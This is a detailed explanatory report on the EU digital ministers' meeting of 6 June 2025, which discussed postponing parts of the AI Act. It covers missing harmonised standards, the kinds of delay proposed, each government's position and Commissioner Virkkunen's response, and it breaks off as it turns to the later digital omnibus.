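# The EU Telecom Council debate of 6 June 2025 on pausing the AI Act

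## The AI Act's deadlines and the missing standards

On 6 June 2025 the European Union's digital ministers met in Luxembourg and publicly discussed postponing parts of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI. They met as the Telecom Council, the part of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council that deals with digital and telecommunications matters. Poland chaired the meeting because it held the Council's rotating six-month presidency. The Act was discussed under "any other business", where ministers receive information and may comment but take no decisions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a postponement in November 2025, and it became law the following year as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

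The dispute was about timing. The Act imposes duties on companies from fixed dates. The EU had planned for companies to meet the most demanding duties by following technical standards, but these were still unfinished in June 2025.

### The original timetable

The Telecom Council itself had given the Act its final approval a year earlier, without discussion, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 21 May 2024* (2024). The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The dates stand in the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), the last article of the Act:

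| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the ban on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on governance, national authorities and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the duties for high-risk AI systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems under Annex I |

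The 2026 amendment moved the two high-risk dates, which in the current *Article 113* are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as approved, sets its deadlines at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after entry into force. It does not tie the start of any duty to the publication of a standard, so a late standard does not change any deadline.

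The Act's strictest product duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which it identifies through two annexes. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Among the listed uses are filtering job applications, setting a person's credit score and pricing their health insurance. Annex I lists EU legislation on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and other regulated goods, and AI that forms part of such a product is also high-risk. Makers of these products got an extra year to comply. In both cases the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has to manage risks, control the quality of data, keep logs and documentation, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure.

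The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, such as large language models. Their providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act eases some of these duties for open-source models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "systemic risk", which carries further duties. The chapter was to apply from 2 August 2025, less than two months after the ministers met. The Commission's power to fine these providers under Article 101 was to begin a year later.

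### How a harmonised standard works

The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems are general. For instance, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify how a company should measure accuracy or what level is sufficient. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail, with test methods and criteria that engineers can apply.

The process begins with a request from the Commission. In May 2023, before the Act was law, the Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of Europe's national standards bodies, which could have refused it but accepted. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten subjects of the request, which include risk management, the quality of datasets, cybersecurity, and conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the law.

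JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society. They join through their national standards bodies and have to reach consensus on the text. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and advisers but do not write the standards. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where national members and other interested parties comment on it, and then normally to a formal vote.

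After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard takes legal effect only with this citation. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system must show what is wrong with it. For any requirement the standard leaves out, the provider must still show that its system complies.

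### Complying without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may meet the Act's requirements by other technical means, and the lack of a standard does not bar it from selling a high-risk AI system. A provider that does not use a standard has to interpret the Act's general terms itself, document its reasoning, and accept the risk that an authority later disagrees.

The effect of a missing standard on a company depends on the product. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment and credit-scoring tools, check their own compliance through internal control. They can do this without a standard, but with less certainty that they comply. A provider of a biometric system that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to examine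 products. If there are no standards and no substitute from the Commission, the provider must use a notified body. Similarly, some of the product laws listed in Annex I let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute, covering all of the AI requirements.

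Companies could not simply use the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

Article 41 allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, by implementing act, if the standards bodies have missed their deadline and the Commission does not expect to cite a standard within a reasonable period. These rules, called "common specifications", carry the same presumption of conformity as a standard. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, is more cautious. In the text reproduced with the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), common specifications are "an exceptional fall back solution", and before using them the Commission should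 consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the standard.

It is debatable whether the Commission could have used this power in June 2025. The standards bodies had missed a deadline, but they were still promising standards for 2026, and a year may or may not count as a reasonable period. The complexity of the work also counted against using it. In April, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had told Euronews (2025) that the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers if needed. There was therefore a legal remedy for late standards that didn't require changing any dates, but the Commission would have had to quickly draft rules that specialists had failed to finish in two years.

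### Where things stood in early June 2025

The standards were originally due on 30 April 2025, according to *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), written for the European Parliament's research service that June. CEN and CENELEC had already reported "significant delays" to the Commission in September 2024. By January 2025 the Commission had drafted a revised request, the *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (European Commission, 2025). In February JTC 21 sent the Commission a preliminary list of six standards, but the European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) described them as working documents. In April the standards bodies said publicly that "the work will extend into 2026", and that editing, assessment by the Commission, consultations and votes still lay ahead (*EU standards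 bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Kroet, 2025).

Sources disagree about the revised deadline. Kroet gave August 2025 as the planned date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the revised request adopted on 23 June, likewise sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 for all the standards. But the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides that the standards bodies prepared for a Council working party in September, gives the new deadline as August 2026. The decision is the better authority on what the Commission ordered, but its deadline was hardly credible, since it left about ten weeks for work that the drafters had already moved into the next year. When the ministers met on 6 June, the new request was not yet in force, and the only binding deadline had passed in April.

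The drafters also explain the delay in the slides. The standards were the first of their kind and technically difficult, consensus took time, and many of the committee's experts had never written a standard. The drafters projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, but still aimed for the fourth quarter of 2026.

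These dates caused alarm because the duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026. Standards arriving that autumn would have come after the duties took effect, and would still have needed the Commission's review and citation in the Official Journal. Companies also need time to redesign their products once they have a standard. Marcelin and Killmayer reported that the Commission's Joint Research Centre had called it crucial to publish the standards before August 2026.

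The code of practice, a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose AI models how to meet their duties, was also late. Providers may rely on it until a harmonised standard exists, and those that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but on 12 May Lucilla Sioli, head of the Commission's AI Office, said that it would come in July. Newman's *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July* (2025) attributes the delay to efforts to align the code with separate guidelines and to win the support of large AI companies, amid pressure from the US government. When the ministers met, there was still no final code for duties that would apply eight weeks later. The Commission received it on 10 July (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

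National authorities were a different case, because here the governments themselves were behind. Each member state had to designate the bodies that would supervise the Act by 2 August 2025. On 13 May, Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), a law firm's country-by-country survey, marked 17 of the 27 member states "Not yet announced", France, Germany and Italy among them. Poland was in the other group, but only with a plan to create a new commission. No government had yet missed the deadline on 6 June. The Commission plainly expected some to do so: in a letter signed on 25 June, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, it told them what to send if their national law was not ready in time. Most were in fact behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*

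The Commission was also late with its guidance. Two days before the ministers met, DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application* (2025) pointed out that the guidelines on prohibited practices had appeared on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect. The law firm still advised companies to keep preparing for the published dates, which nobody had formally proposed to change.

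### Who can change the dates

The dates are set in Article 113 of the Act, so changing them means amending the Act through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission makes a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both adopt the same text. The Council may ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot make one itself. The Commission can update some technical details of the Act alone, such as the annexes on conformity assessment, but not the dates. A national government cannot grant its own companies a delay, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state.

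Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026. The position reflected a deal between the institutions, and the Council approved it on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026, preamble).

The Telecom Council could therefore not have paused anything on 6 June 2025, even if all 27 ministers had wanted to and the agenda had allowed a vote. The ministers could, however, show the Commission how much support a proposal would find. Almost fourteen months remained to delay the high-risk duties, due in August 2026, but there was very little time left to delay those for general-purpose AI models. The Commission had not yet made a proposal when lawyers at Covington calculated, on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech on 12 June, that Parliament and the Council would have to finish negotiating before 10 July for Parliament to vote before its summer break.

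## What "stop the clock" meant

In EU law-making, to "stop the clock" means to postpone the dates when legal duties start to apply without changing the duties themselves. The phrase came into the AI Act debate from sustainability law, where it had a fairly exact meaning. By the time the ministers met, people were using it for several kinds of delay that would have affected companies quite differently.

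### The sustainability precedent

On 26 February 2025 the Commission published Omnibus I, a package to lighten two sustainability laws. One makes companies report on their social and environmental impact. The other makes them look for and address human-rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains, which is called "due diligence". One proposal in the package changed the laws' dates and another changed the duties. Parliament and the Council passed the new dates first. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Brief update omnibus stop the clock directive comes into force* (2025) notes that the proposal on duties was still a draft when the new dates became law.

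*Directive (EU) 2025/794* replaced the original dates with later calendar dates, none of which depends on an event. Companies due to start reporting on the financial year 2025 now start with 2027, and those due to start with 2026 now start with 2028. The large public-interest companies that already had to report on 2024 got no extra time. The first group of companies subject to the due diligence rules got one more year, until 26 July 2028, and governments got one more year to write those rules into national law.

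The directive's recitals justify the reporting delay on the grounds that companies should not spend money on duties that the EU's upcoming simplification might reduce. For due diligence, they add that companies need time to prepare and to use guidelines that the Commission had not yet issued. The argument about guidelines resembles the one about the AI Act, but missing technical standards were not a reason for the directive's delays.

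DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), a position paper that the digital industry's trade association published on 4 June, contains a closer parallel, the Medical Devices Regulation. In April 2020 the EU postponed that regulation by a year, to 26 May 2021, because of the pandemic and because governments were slow to designate notified bodies. As with the AI Act, companies lacked part of the system they needed to comply.

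The sustainability directive was also attractive because it passed quickly. It went from proposal to publication in about seven weeks, and Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) ranks it among the fastest EU legislative procedures ever. A text that changes only dates leaves less to negotiate. Kai Zenner, head of staff to a German member of the European Parliament, said in Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that substantial revisions would probably take longer than changing a few words about enforcement dates.

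### The Presidency's note

The idea of a pause was already in Brussels before Poland raised it. On 26 May, a week before the Polish Presidency's note, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application* that the Commission was considering a postponement, possibly to make room for targeted amendments. This would have followed the order of Omnibus I, which changed the dates first and left changes to the duties for later.

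The Presidency's paper for the ministers is *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025), document 9383/25 of 2 June. Its ten pages cover data protection, cybersecurity and reporting duties as well as AI, and mostly summarise what the Presidency had heard from others.

The main event was a round table on 10 April, which ACT (2025), the association of commercial broadcasters, places in Brussels. Commission representatives attended, and a footnote in the note lists 13 associations and alliances:

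- the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, BusinessEurope and the European Roundtable for Industry, which speak for business in general;
- DIGITALEUROPE, DOT Europe, the EU Tech Alliance, the European Enterprise Alliance, the European Digital SME Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council;
- Connect Europe, the European Data Centre Association, the European Cyber Security Organisation and the broadcasters.

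No trade union, consumer group or civil-rights organisation is on the list. The Presidency also mentions detailed written contributions from "numerous organisations", without naming them, so the 13 on the list may not have been its only source. It had consulted governments separately, through a working-party debate on 14 March about how the AI Act fits with the EU's data protection law and a questionnaire on digital tools. As the note describes them, neither was about postponing the Act.

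The postponement is one row in a long table that pairs problems with possible solutions. The idea, listed under "Expanding compliance timelines", is to apply the stop-the-clock mechanism of Omnibus I to technology laws, postponing their dates "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The row lists the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. It includes neither the length of the delay nor which of the AI Act's duties it would cover.

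The row is also ambiguous. It proposes to reuse the mechanism of Omnibus I, which moved fixed dates to other fixed dates. The word "if" may only give the reason for doing so again, or it may mean that a law should not apply while its standards are missing, which would be a different mechanism. The associations disagreed about which they wanted. DIGITALEUROPE asked for high-risk duties to start 12 months after the relevant standard, and AmCham EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) asked for the same in July. BusinessEurope wanted a two-year extension and several grace periods, according to MLex's *EU digital rulebook needs to be simplified, trade association says* (2025).

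### Whose proposal was it?

The press attributed the "stop the clock" proposal to Poland. In *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote on 3 June that Poland "has proposed delaying the dates of application". On the day of the meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, announced that Poland would "formally propose" the mechanism.

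The wording of the note does not support this. The Presidency attributes the ideas to stakeholders and writes that its summary "is offered for further analysis". It also could not formally propose an amendment to the Act. DLA Piper used the looser phrase "Polish-led initiative". *Keep it simple* (Rauer and Seinen, 2025) also refers to Poland's proposals, but adds that they derive from industry's input.

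The reporters' reading had some basis, however. The Presidency chose which ideas to print, introduced them as ideas that "should be recommended", and ended by asking everyone to support faster simplification. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reports that Dariusz Standerski, who spoke for the Presidency, promoted the mechanism in the public session. Poland put an industry idea before the ministers and evidently liked it, but the note contains no Polish proposal to delay the AI Act, so it is inaccurate to cite it as one.

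### Industry's calls on 5 and 6 June

Two business groups outside the 13 also made appeals that week. CCIA Europe (2025), which represents computer, communications and internet firms, made its appeal in a reply to a Commission consultation on the use of AI. Andrews dates the reply to 5 June (though the same article also puts the ministers' meeting on that day). CCIA Europe wanted more time for the rules on general-purpose AI models, because the code of practice, the guidelines and the template for summarising training data were all missing less than two months before the rules were due to start. It also wanted to postpone other requirements "where standards are unavailable or delayed", and to give companies time to correct breaches made in good faith before any penalty. It did not say how long any of this should last. The reply does not use the phrase "stop the clock". The phrase appears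 in *AI Act* (2025), a press release that CCIA Europe addressed to the EU's heads of government three weeks later.

Helzer and Torres supported a delay on 6 June, for partly different reasons. They too pointed to missing guidance and to national authorities and an AI Office that were not ready. But they wrote that the problem was also "substance": vague definitions, high costs for small firms, and burdens on the American developers whose models European companies use. Postponement alone would not fix these problems. A company that finds the definition of a high-risk AI system too vague in 2026 will still find it too vague in 2027 unless somebody rewrites it.

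### Five things called a pause

The terms for a delay remained imprecise all summer. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that on 4 July Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out a "stop the clock", a "grace period" and a "pause" in a single sentence. The proposals in circulation fall into five groups.

**Postponement to a fixed date** is what "stop the clock" meant in Omnibus I. The law sets a later date, and the duties start then whether or not the standards exist. Everyone can plan for that date. The risk is that the standards are delayed again and the EU has to postpone a second time.

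**Conditional application** makes a requirement's start date depend on an event. DIGITALEUROPE wanted each requirement to apply automatically 12 months after its standard appeared, so a requirement whose standard appeared on 2 July 2026 would become binding on 2 July 2027. German industry asked for 36 months in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* and called this a "stop-the-clock" mechanism, a broad use of the term.

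Such a rule guarantees companies time to prepare, but several standards cover the high-risk requirements, so under DIGITALEUROPE's rule different requirements for the same product could start on different days. Companies' own experts also help to write the standards, and companies that don't want the duties would benefit from delaying them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, raises this danger for any postponement, but it is greatest when there is no final date. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal had no final date, and it would also have abolished common specifications, the Commission's fallback.

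**A grace period** keeps the start date but applies the rules more leniently at first, for example by suspending penalties. CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems* describes an informal paper in which Poland later suggested suspending fines under Article 99 for six to twelve months while national authorities kept their supervisory powers. The Act already gave providers of general-purpose AI models a one-year grace period.

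A grace period may instead exempt existing products. Under Article 111, a high-risk AI system already on the market is exempt from most of the duties until its design changes significantly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarified that new units of the same model share the exemption. If postponement moves the cut-off along with the start date, every system launched during the extra time also qualifies as an existing product.

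**An informal understanding not to enforce** leaves the law unchanged. Standerski suggested one after the meeting for the rules on general-purpose AI models, because no amendment could arrive before August. The Commission would refrain from taking governments to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the rules. Companies would have needed similar restraint from the authorities that supervise them, for which there is some precedent. The lawyer Eduardo Ustaran reminded Andrews that after the two "Schrems" judgments, in which the Court struck down rules for sending personal data abroad, data protection authorities did not pursue companies immediately but gave them time to adjust.

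**Cutting the duties** means removing them permanently, whereas a delay only postpones them, but the two were often proposed together. The DIGITALEUROPE paper that asks for the 12-month rule also asks the EU to abolish the registration of high-risk AI systems and to stop authorities from inspecting source code. CCIA Europe wanted some emotion-recognition tools removed from the high-risk category.

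### One system under four kinds of delay

Suppose a company sells software for screening job applications, an Annex III use with an original deadline of 2 August 2026. It redesigns its product often, so the exemption for existing systems does not help it. Suppose also that a single standard covering all the requirements appears, with the Commission's citation, on 1 January 2027.

| Kind of delay | Duties bind from | Fines possible from | Who bears the uncertainty |
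|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | The company, for five months without a standard |
| Postponement by one year | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | The company, if the standard slips past the new date |
| Conditional application, 12 months after the standard | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | Everyone until the standard appears, above all job applicants |
| Grace period of 12 months on fines | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | The company, but without fines for the first year |
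| Informal understanding | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 in law, later in practice | The company, which cannot enforce the promise |

A one-year postponement leaves the company seven months to work with the standard, but a six-month postponement would end on 2 February 2027, barely a month after the standard appeared. If the standard slipped to 2028, the company would again face binding duties without it, even after a one-year postponement.

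Conditional application removes that risk for the company and shifts it to the people whose applications the software sorts. They could not know until January 2027 when the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight would protect them. Each month of delay in the standard would postpone that protection by a month. If the period were 36 months, as German industry proposed, instead of 12, the duties would start on 1 January 2030.

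With a grace period, the company has to comply from August 2026 based on its own reading of the law, and may have to redo some of the work when the standard is published. An authority could still find the product non-compliant but could not fine the company until August 2027. Whether it could then fine the company for a breach committed during the grace period would depend on how lawmakers drafted the suspension.

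An informal understanding not to enforce the rules would look much like a formal delay, as long as it held. But companies would still be bound by the rules and could be fined from the first day, and a company selling in 27 countries would have to trust the supervisors in each of them. Even if the Commission promised not to sue governments, a national authority could still fine the company.

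## What ministers and the Commissioner said on 6 June 2025

### The official record

The Presidency's note was item 10(d) of the agenda, one of fifteen items under "any other business". The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025) record only that the Council "took note of the information provided by the Presidency". The ministers did not vote, adopted no conclusions and gave the Commission no mandate. The minutes name no speakers on the item and do not mention the AI Act. This does not prove that nobody spoke, because the minutes use the same wording for nearly every such item.

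The day's decisions concerned other subjects. Ministers adopted a recommendation on managing large cyber crises, approved conclusions on reliable communications networks and discussed satellites in a closed session. Their lunch discussion of AI was about investment in "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, according to *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, a letter to the Dutch parliament from government members Karremans and van Marum (2025).

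The Council of the EU's *Media advisory* (2025) listed the simplification item for about 14.15, in public session, and the next item for 14.25. If the meeting kept to that schedule, the Presidency, the Commission and every government that wanted to speak shared about ten minutes. The AI Act was only one of the laws in the note.

### Did the ministers debate a pause?

Accounts of the meeting conflict. Rauer and Seinen, writing in the Irish Law Society's *Gazette*, state that the ideas were "presented but not discussed".

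The best evidence to the contrary comes from *Televiestintäneuvosto 6.6.2025*, by Kaivola and Simpura (2025), two members of the Finnish delegation. They report that the Presidency wanted a mechanism for postponing technology laws whose standards are not ready, and gave the AI Act as its example. Some governments then spoke in favour of simplification, but did not fully agree on whether delaying the AI Act would be good. Kaivola and Simpura noted that there was no significant discussion of three other items that afternoon, but made no such remark about this one.

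The press accounts are consistent with the Finnish report. Both heise's *AI Regulation* and Bertuzzi's *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (2025) attribute different positions to different governments.

Karremans and van Marum describe the same item without mentioning a pause, but record that a few governments spoke about reducing the regulatory burden. The summary on the Council's website, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 June 2025* (Council of the EU, 2025), does not mention the AI Act.

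The public exchange was therefore short and had no outcome. Rauer and Seinen may have meant that ministers did not discuss the note's ideas one by one, which is likely given the schedule. Bertuzzi's phrase "formally raised" is correct only in that the option was in a paper on the agenda.

### What each government wanted

Five governments took a recognisable position at the meeting. A sixth, the Dutch, set out its position in writing the same day.

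| Government | Who spoke | Position | Effect on the AI Act's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | Jan Kavalírek, deputy minister of industry and trade | Two more years for parts not yet in force | Two years later |
| Germany | Karsten Wildberger, digital minister | Open to reviewing an extension because the standards were late | Possibly later, length not stated |
| Poland | Dariusz Standerski, deputy digital minister, for the Presidency | A way to postpone rules if standards are missing, and a plan for the added months | Later, if standards are missing |
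| Denmark | Caroline Stage Olsen, digital minister | A moratorium on new digital rules, and reform of data protection law | None |
| Spain | Óscar López, digital minister | Simplification without deregulation; clocks synchronised, not stopped | None requested |
| Netherlands | The government, in a written reply to parliament | A pause would not be responsible | None |

Kavalírek made the most far-reaching request. Andrews reports that he wanted to postpone all the parts not yet in force, while heise refers to only some of them. If Andrews is right, the duties for general-purpose AI models would have started in August 2027, those for Annex III systems in August 2028 and those for Annex I systems in August 2029. Kavalírek argued that the requirements were so large and complex that private companies in particular needed more time. That argument would hold even if the standards came out on schedule.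 He asked the Commission to consider including the delay in its planned digital omnibus, which could not have arrived before the first of these duties took effect in August 2025.

Germany's Wildberger was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", according to Table.Media's *AI Act: A 'stop the clock' approach becomes increasingly likely* (2025). This committed Germany to examining an extension but not to voting for one, a more cautious position than some headlines suggested. He argued that companies lacked a critical prerequisite for complying as long as the standards were missing, which was a narrower reason than the Czech one.

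Standerski chaired the session, according to PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025), although the Council's programme had listed his superior, Krzysztof Gawkowski. On the sidelines he told Politico that a delay "could be reasonable" while the specifics were unknown. But he added that it would be "in vain" to postpone enforcement for 12 months and do nothing in the meantime. He wanted governments to decide both how long the delay should be and how to use it.

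heise describes the Danish demand as going much further than the German one, but it was a different demand. Stage Olsen wanted the EU to stop making new digital rules and to reform the General Data Protection Regulation, which in the Danish view held back AI development. The AI Act was already law, so a moratorium on new rules would have left its dates as they were. Denmark did support stopping the clock by October, as Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* reports, but that was not its request in June.

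López supported simpler AI rules but warned against treating simplification as deregulation. He pointed out that the Act already offers companies help, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which they can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Andrews quotes him as saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Synchronising might mean better coordination between laws and authorities, or making duties and standards start together, which could require a later date. López did not ask for a pause, but he did not rule out every change to the timetable.

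The Dutch position appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), a written exchange between the government and the lower house. A motion by members Martens-America and Vermeer had asked the government to seek an omnibus for digital laws and to argue for pausing implementation where relevant, with explicit attention to the AI Act. In the exchange, Party for Freedom members asked whether the government would press for such a pause in Luxembourg.

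The government answered on 6 June that it would carry out the motion by calling for the omnibus. It did not consider a pause in the AI Act responsible, because companies and public authorities needed clarity soon about the rules for developing and using AI. It wanted to prioritize the standards and set up a sandbox as soon as possible. The words "where relevant" let the government claim to be following the motion without requesting a pause.

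In Luxembourg the Netherlands called for the omnibus, and Karremans and van Marum then told parliament that they considered the motion settled. They do not mention the Netherlands speaking against a pause at the meeting. The Dutch objection is therefore firm evidence of the government's view, but not that the other ministers heard it.

These accounts record no view on postponement from the other 21 governments, which therefore cannot be counted as supporters. Kaivola and Simpura noted Finland's contributions on four other items but none on this one. According to the Riksdagen's *Transport-, telekommunikations- och energifrågor* (2025), the Swedish minister Erik Slottner discussed the agenda with the parliament's EU committee beforehand, and nobody raised a pause. Slottner was worried that 27 countries might interpret the AI Act differently, which was an argument for closer cooperation between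 authorities regardless of the starting date.

In *AI Act CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*, Stieffatre later named Poland, Czechia and Germany as countries where the idea of a pause was gaining ground. Amending the Act would need the support of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and the visible support on 6 June was far short of that.

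### Virkkunen's answer

The day before the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called it a "good opportunity" to hear governments' concerns about the Act, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Her position mattered more than any minister's because only the Commission could propose new dates.

At the meeting, the Commissioner said that if the standards and guidelines came too late, the EU "should not rule out" a delay to parts of the Act in the coming months. PYMNTS describes this as her first acknowledgement that a delay was possible. She did not commit the Commission to proposing a delay, or say which parts would be postponed or for how long.

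The condition for a postponement was also vague. Kaivola and Simpura mention only missing standards, while the quotation in Andrews also includes guidelines. Standards bodies write the standards, but the Commission writes the guidelines itself, so if late guidelines were enough, the Commission could meet the condition by missing its own deadlines.

Virkkunen also said that industry needed legal certainty and warned that "this discussion has already created much uncertainty". She said it had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. Kaivola and Simpura understood her to mean that companies' commitment to complying had weakened. PYMNTS and Stieffatre both reported her conditional sentence without the warning, which makes her sound more favourable to a delay than she was.

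At the press conference afterwards, she was more reassuring about the original timetable. She ruled out any "backslide" from the Act's main objectives. Rauer and Seinen report that she expected the code of practice within weeks and promised that the other guidelines and standards would arrive before the provisions they supported took effect. Keeping that promise would have made a delay unnecessary, but the Commission could not guarantee the timing of standards that other organisations were writing, and those organisations had already said their work would run into 2026.

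A Commission spokesperson told Andrews that "all options remain open". Kai Zenner, who worked for the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, described the Commission as "heavily divided", with camps fighting each other.

### The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause relied on three disputable premises: companies need standards to comply, the standards will be late, and they will be finished if given more time.

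Wildberger's argument that companies lacked a critical prerequisite overstates the legal position, since standards are voluntary. Companies can comply without them, but doing so costs more and carries more risk. This is a reason to give companies some relief, but a weaker reason to move every date, since temporarily suspending fines would remove much of the same risk.

The premise that the standards would be late was the strongest of the three. The drafters' own forecasts supported it, although Virkkunen's promise contradicted it. The Dutch government agreed that standards were needed but wanted the EU to speed them up instead of delaying the law. That would have been better if it had been possible, but the Commission could not order a committee of outside experts to reach consensus sooner, and giving the work priority did not guarantee that it would finish before August 2026.

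It is less clear whether more time would produce the standards. In an interview with Bertuzzi published on 11 June, Standerski described "two extremes" in the debate. Some people feared that the rules would never apply if their start depended on a condition. Others feared that "nothing will change" after a postponement of, for example, six months.

Standerski wanted any delay to be conditional, so that the standards and the code of practice would be in place when the corresponding duties begin. He said other governments had told him during and after the meeting that they did not want to freeze enforcement. A conditional delay would avoid an arbitrary extension that ends with the standards still missing, but companies would still have an incentive to slow the drafting. A final date would limit that incentive, but Standerski did not propose one in the interview.

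In the meantime, he wanted authorities from several countries to run joint sandboxes so that they would develop a shared understanding of compliance. He also wanted more money for the Commission's AI Office in the next EU budget. He thought the worst outcome would be 27 different ways of implementing the Act. These measures could help authorities prepare and make the rules more consistent, but they would not by themselves finish a technical standard.

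### The problem of general-purpose AI models

Standerski wanted the same condition to apply to general-purpose AI models. He asked Bertuzzi how governments were supposed to "introduce general-purpose AI in our countries" without the code. According to Bertuzzi, discussions inside the Commission had so far covered only the high-risk requirements.

The case for delay was different here because the Commission expected the code in early July, so there might be little or no gap between the rules and the document that explained them. But the Commission and the member states also had to assess and approve the code before it counted as a recognised way to comply. That assessment could run past 2 August if a government asked for changes.

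Standerski suggested the informal understanding on enforcement because the Commission did not plan to propose an amendment until the last quarter of the year. His version would have protected governments from lawsuits by the Commission, but the duties fell on the companies that provide the models. It would have helped those companies only if the Commission's AI Office, which was to supervise them, had also refrained from enforcing those duties.

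### The cost of waiting

Even if all three premises were true, a pause might do more harm than good. Virkkunen and the Dutch government both argued that companies have less reason to prepare for the rules if they do not know when the rules will start. The lawyer Eduardo Ustaran told Andrews that a pause could help everyone involved, but that it would be "unwise" for companies to stop working towards compliance.

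This objection applies more strongly to a long debate than to a new date. Companies would have known when to be ready if the EU had quickly adopted an amendment with a fixed date or clearly refused to change the timetable. Virkkunen offered neither in her answer, which prolonged the uncertainty she was warning about.

Zenner objected for a different reason. He said that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations on the Act that its deadlines left too little time for technical standards. He therefore accepted much of the criticism of the timetable, but thought that authorities should now implement the law as well as they could. He told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its values and plans after "just a little bit of opposition".

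He was concerned about the EU's credibility. If companies learn that pressure can move a deadline, they may prepare less seriously for the next one. Supporters of a pause could reply that enforcing rules without the promised standards also damages credibility, especially when public bodies have missed their own deadlines. Which risk is greater depends on the length of the delay and the reason for it. IAPP's *Don't abandon our values*, an opinion article against weakening or significantly delaying the Act, accepts that a few more months for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". That delay would be much shorter than the two years Czechia wanted, though it would still move the original dates.

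## From the debate to the digital omnibus and the amended law

### A summer without a decision

The Commission continued to consult governments after the meeting of 6 June and proposed a delay more than five months later. In the memorandum to its proposal, COM(2025) 836, the Commission reports that it discussed digital simplification in June and September with Council working parties, where national officials prepare the ministers' decisions, and asked for governments' views.

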